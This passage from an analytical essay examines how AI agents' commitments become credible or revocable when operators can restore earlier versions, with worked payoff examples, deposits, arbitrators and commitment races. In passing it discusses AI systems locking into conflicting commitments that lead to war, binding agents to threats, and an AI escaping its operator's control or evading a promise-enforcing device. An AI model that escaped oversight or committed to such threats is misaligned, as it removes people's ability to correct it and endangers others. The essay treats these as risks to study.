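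In research on repeated relationships, by contrast, the promisor's private information does affect the best contract. Li cites Halac (2012) and Fahn and Klein (2019), among others. In those models, promises are credible because the relationship is worth continuing, and the researchers look for the equilibrium that is best for the promisor or for both sides. Li suggests that one of these two differences explains the disagreement. A client who expects to buy every month therefore has less reason to assume the worst than one who buys once.

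### Who else could order a restore

The calculations treat the supplier as one person weighing gains against losses. In practice, several people inside and outside the company may be able to restore an earlier version or force someone else to.

| Who | Why they might do it | Would the supplier's deposit deter them? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with restore rights | To fix a fault, or to earn a commission on the surcharge | Only if the company makes them answer for the loss |
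| The cloud or model provider | It withdraws the bound version or recovers from an outage | No, because the deposit isn't the provider's money |
| A court or regulator | The bound version breaks some law, or another party has a claim on the goods | No |
| A new owner | It wants higher prices or uses its own agent | Yes, if it takes over the contract and the deposit |
| A liquidator | It must raise money for creditors | Partly, because the creditors lose the deposit, but the parts may be worth more |

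Even a client who rightly trusts the managers not to cheat may therefore face a considerable risk. Suppose the chance of a restore before delivery is 5% from a dishonest employee, 5% from an engineer fixing a fault, and 10% each from the provider, a sale of the company, and insolvency. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one restore is 1 − 0.95² × 0.9³, or about 34%, just below the client's limit of 40%.

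*Turning the Ratchet* lists changes of leadership among the reasons an organization may not keep its long-term promises. The same happens when an official agrees a price with an investor in a power station and a successor demands a lower one after the investor has built it.

Reputation restrains an operator least when it is insolvent, because a company that is closing down has no future sales to protect. In many countries a liquidator can also abandon unprofitable contracts, leaving the client to claim damages alongside the other creditors and perhaps recover very little. Money that a third party already holds for the client is much safer, if the parties have drafted the arrangement properly.

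Courts can also reverse a change of control to benefit the injured party. Alston & Bird describe a case in which a court found that a company had broken its contract with a video game subsidiary it had bought. The court ordered the company to reinstate the subsidiary's chief executive and extended the subsidiary's sales deadline by more than eight months. A court might similarly make the supplier put the bound version back in charge of an order, although awarding money would usually be simpler.

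### Does the agent's alteration still matter?

If a deposit makes the supplier deliver, the client may see no need for the agent to have altered itself. The alteration adds only *k* to the supplier's cost of a breach, so when *k* is 1, it reduces the necessary deposit from 5 to 4. A client who could get a deposit of 5 might reasonably ignore the alteration.

But the deposit gives only the supplier a reason to deliver, while the alteration also guards against an agent that demands a surcharge the supplier never wanted. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may work poorly on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If so, changing what the agent wants may be the better remedy. Raub's analysis supports this use of self-binding. In it, selfish parties who could alter their own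 preferences would do so to gain trust, and somebody who shared their interests would do it for them, much as parents try to shape their children's preferences.

If a deposit has reduced the chance of a restore to 5%, an alteration that raises the agent's own reliability from 70% to 95% increases the value of prepaying from about 0.65 to about 3.0.

The alteration also makes a deliberate breach harder to pass off as an accident. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier deliberately breaks the deal and that, when it doesn't, an unaltered agent breaks it by mistake 20% of the time. When the client receives a demand for a surcharge, the probability that the supplier intended it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. If the bound version makes this mistake 1% of the time, the probability rises to about 92%. Clients who would have forgiven an apparent glitch then have good reason to leave.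 If this raises *d* from 0.25 to 1, the discount factor needed to keep the supplier honest falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

A restore may also leave evidence, since somebody has to load the earlier version or change the routing, and ordinary systems log such actions. In the video game case, the buyer's chief executive had discussed strategies with an AI chatbot, and the court compared the chat logs with what he then did. A court could use the supplier's restore logs in the same way if they survive and it can obtain them. A supplier that planned the breach carefully might delete them, so the client should ask from the start for copies to go to an outsider.

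## When the power to undo a commitment is desirable

So far, the supplier's power to restore an earlier version of its agent has been a problem for the client, but it can also help both sides. Suppose the parts cost the supplier 2 to make and are worth 10 to the client, so at a price of 6 each side gains 4, as in the original example. The supplier's agent trains itself to refuse any price below 7. The client also has an agent, which has trained itself to refuse any price above 5. Neither agent knew the other's limit, and now no price is acceptable to both.

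If neither operator can restore an earlier version of its agent, both sides get 0. If each can do so by giving up 1 unit of payoff, either can give way.

| | Client restores | Client does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier restores | Price 6: each gets 3 | Price 5: supplier gets 2, client gets 5 |
| Supplier does nothing | Price 7: supplier gets 5, client gets 2 | No deal: each gets 0 |

This is a game of chicken. Each operator would rather the other gave way, but would rather give way itself than lose the deal. In one equilibrium, each side restores with probability 0.5, so they miss the deal a quarter of the time and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. That is less than the 4 each would get if neither agent had bound itself, but much better than a certain 0.

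### How often commitments collide

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) analyzes a game in which two players can each commit to a share of a surplus, at a small cost, or stay flexible. Incompatible commitments destroy the surplus. If they play only once, nobody commits to less than the whole surplus. In one type of equilibrium, both players choose at random between demanding everything and staying flexible, and they demand everything more often when committing costs less. For example, if committing costs 0.05 and each player values their share when both stay flexible at 0.6, each demands everything 87.5% of the time. Both therefore demand everything, and destroy the surplus, about 77% of the time.

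The outlook is better if the players meet repeatedly and each division sets a precedent for the next. Pei shows that patient players can then commit to equal shares almost every time.

People may not need repeated dealings with the same partner to settle on an equal split. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) asked pairs of participants to divide 12 euros, with a new partner each round. When only the person receiving the offer could commit irrevocably, that person typically demanded about half, although theory predicted a demand for 10 euros. When both could commit, both chose about half, and by the late rounds they lost almost no money to failed deals. The researchers think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results.

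This is good evidence that irrevocable commitments don't have to end badly when a fair split is obvious. But the supplier and the client don't know each other's costs, and their agents may not share the participants' sense of fairness.

### Threats and mistakes

An agent that refuses any price below 7 is making a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it helps people who want to threaten others as well as those who want to cooperate. Ransomware gangs, for example, could extort more money if victims knew that paying would get their data back. AI-controlled weapons could make it easier to back complicated demands with credible threats.

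As in the house buyer's case, backups weaken a threat that would hurt the side making it if carried out, because the victim can expect the operator to restore an earlier version of the agent instead of letting it follow through.

Agents can also commit to the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. The stakes were far higher with Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. If something had triggered it by mistake, there would have been little chance of stopping it.

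The power to intervene doesn't help if nobody uses it. In 2003 an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it. An operator who has weeks before a delivery is due is in a much better position to notice and correct a mistake.

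### Racing to commit first

If the supplier's agent commits to a minimum price of 7 before the client's agent commits to anything, the client does best to pay 7. The client's agent can gain in the same way by committing first, so both agents have a reason to hurry.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the advantage of committing first could lead advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. A system that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment it already knows about, so it does better to commit before it learns of one. "First" therefore depends on what each system has learned about the other, and only loosely on clock time. *The "Commitment Races" problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Their ideas of an unfair demand differ slightly, and when they meet years later, they are locked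 into a war.

Kokotajlo argues that even if people rarely get into such fights, an AI could bind itself much more easily than a person can, by altering its code, and might care less about its reputation.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) objects that a superintelligent AI has no real need to hurry to commit, because it can avoid looking at a rival's commitment until it has chosen its own. If the two commitments then conflict slightly, graduated penalties could keep the damage small. For example, two sides that each demand 51% of a pie could end up with 47% each. But the post's author later found a potentially fatal flaw. An AI might still do better by yielding to an agent that had committed too early to take any of this into account, which would reward early commitment again.

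When restoring an earlier version of an agent costs little, the parties have much less reason to race to commit first. Suppose the client can make a final offer. Without a commitment, the supplier would accept any price above 2. If its agent is bound to refuse anything below 7, the supplier will restore an earlier version for any price above 2 + *k*, where *k* is the cost of restoring. The commitment therefore raises the price by *k*, or by 5 if *k* is larger than that. If the client knows that the supplier can restore for free, the supplier's agent gains nothing by committing first.

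The power to undo a commitment only helps with agents whose operators can step in, whereas Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with AI systems acting for themselves. An agent that escaped its operator's control would also escape this limit on its commitments, but that escape would be a safety failure.

### The advantage of seeming unable to restore

The same calculation gives the supplier a reason to make restoring expensive. If *k* rises from 1 to 5 and the client can see this, the final price rises from 3 to 7.

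Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, shows that a bargainer's share rises with the marginal cost of backing down. Dutta (2012), in *Bargaining with revoking costs*, also finds that higher costs of backing down improve a player's position. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes Schelling's example of union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. The officials stir up their members before the negotiations, which makes it harder to accept less than $2.

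An operator could do the same by deleting its backups. The race would then be between the operators instead of the agents, and if both operators deleted their backups, the deadlock between 7 and 5 could become permanent.

Making commitments conditional may not prevent this. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But each might keep its commitment unconditional in case the other exploited the promise by demanding more.

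The supplier could also keep its backups and claim to have deleted them, but the client can't check, so it has good reason to doubt the claim and hold out for a lower price.

An operator may prefer a commitment that occasionally fails. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who can choose an AI that can only cooperate. Others can see this choice, and some cooperate in response. If the restriction fails with a small, known probability, the AI becomes more attractive to its user, who still gets others' cooperation but sometimes has the chance to cheat.

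The supplier's original promise works similarly. If the client thinks there is a 10% chance of a restore, prepaying is still worth 3. When *k* is 1, the supplier expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, more than the 4 it would get from a promise that always held. An operator's wish to keep its backups therefore doesn't prove that it is worried about safety.

### Deals that need a promise

An operator that can restore its agent from a backup whenever it likes loses deals like the supplier's original deal, and the losses could be much greater between countries. Leskelä notes that, according to standard theories of international relations, war is hard to avoid mainly because countries lack reliable ways to commit to peace. Even countries that never fight spend heavily on arms because they can't trust each other.

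*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the First World War. Germany might not have fought if Russia could have credibly promised not to expand.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a future version of this problem, in which AI might give the United States a decisive military advantage over its rivals. To reassure them, the United States could make it difficult or impossible for itself to use this advantage against them. If it did this by retraining a military AI, a secret backup of the old version would defeat the purpose.

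People and AI systems might also need to make promises to each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that halting a capable AI can cause both sides a loss that a credible promise would avoid. But any device that enforces the promise would have to bind an AI that might later become clever enough to evade it, so the device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage over the AI.

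These are strong reasons to want credible promises, but a mistaken commitment would also do the most damage in such cases. Ideally, operators could make their promises credible without making their threats credible too.

### Why promises may be easier to verify

Leskelä suggests that this may happen to some extent without special effort, because many ways of verifying a commitment require work from the other side. A client who wants the parts will gladly inspect the agent that promises to deliver them, but has little reason to spend money confirming that an agent will refuse any price below 7. Leskelä draws an analogy to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages if nobody pays.

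The exception is a simple automatic device, which suits destructive threats well and is something the victim can understand without a costly inspection. But the victim has to know about the device, and Leskelä remarks that the Soviet Union told outsiders little about its automatic launch system.

Easier verification could reduce this advantage. If the client's software automatically checked every attestation report it received, it would verify threats as readily as promises. Operators who want to give up the power to restore an agent from backup should therefore do so for particular promises, with the other side's participation, rather than making all of the agent's commitments irrevocable.

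### Backups of the bound version

The bound version can have backups too, which can make its commitment stronger. Suppose a rival buyer wants the parts and breaks into the supplier's servers to delete the agent that has promised them to the client. If the supplier has another copy of the bound version, it can restore that copy and deliver as agreed. If the rival has an 80% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others, a single copy has a 20% chance of surviving. With ten copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 89%.

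A country could protect a threat of retaliation much as Perimeter does, by binding an agent to retaliate and storing copies of it in many different places.

A supplier that holds copies of both versions can therefore run whichever one it wants. If a neutral party held a copy of the bound version and the warehouse took instructions only from that copy, the supplier's own backups would matter much less.

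Restoring an earlier version can help keep a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, whereas people can't reliably forget on demand. If the client shows the supplier's agent a secret design to get a quote, the supplier can then restore a snapshot from before the conversation. The client still has to trust the supplier not to keep a later snapshot or a log.

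### Restoring with permission

An operator could keep the power to restore but agree to limit its use, for example by requiring the other side's consent. If the supplier's agent has promised to deliver, the client will refuse a restore that would lead to a surcharge, but if the agent has threatened to refuse any price below 7, the client will allow one. This rule preserves the promise and removes the threat, much as people can ordinarily release others from promises made to them.

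But if the bound version develops a serious fault, the client could demand money for its consent. The rule also fails when two sellers' agents promise each other to keep prices high, since neither seller has a reason to release the other. Chan and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents may harm people outside the agreement.

An independent arbitrator could handle such cases by allowing restores only for reasons the parties listed in advance, such as a dangerous fault or a court order. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that the parties reverse a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its own rules.

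Even an imperfect arbitrator could make a large difference. In the earlier example of a six-month wait, a jump in the market price gave the supplier a 47% chance of wanting to restore, which made prepaying a bad deal. Suppose the arbitrator wrongly approves one in ten of these restores, and there is also a 10% chance of a real fault. The total probability of a restore is then

1 − (1 − 0.047) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

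Prepaying is now worth about 2.6, even if every restore breaks the deal.

Chan and colleagues also point out that frequent reversals would make business less predictable, and that developers might supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes were easy to undo. They suggest insurance in which users pay premiums or part of the cost of each reversal.

The arbitrator might also be unavailable when needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an extreme example in which an AI may change its values only with human approval, but a war has killed everyone who could approve. The operator of an ordinary agent could keep the right to stop it immediately and need permission only to replace it with a different version. This would limit the harm from a malfunction without giving the supplier a version that would ask for more money.

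For ordinary trade, a simpler rule may be to allow any restore as long as the operator gives notice and pays compensation. Notice gives the client time to look for another supplier. If the compensation covers the client's whole loss, the operator will restore only when keeping the version bound by the commitment would cost it more. Money can't undo a physical injury, however, so agents that could cause one need stricter limits.

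The agents could also agree in advance on what happens if their commitments conflict, so that they don't need an operator to step in. A simple rule would be to split the difference, so a seller's minimum of 7 and a buyer's maximum of 5 would give a price of 6. But a seller that expected this would set its minimum at 9, which would raise the price to 7.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes work by DiGiovanni and colleagues that avoids this problem by giving each side no more than it would have got by conceding. In the parts example, the client could pay 7, with 5 going to the supplier and 2 to charity. Each side would get 3, and the supplier would gain nothing by setting a higher minimum, because it would still receive only 5.
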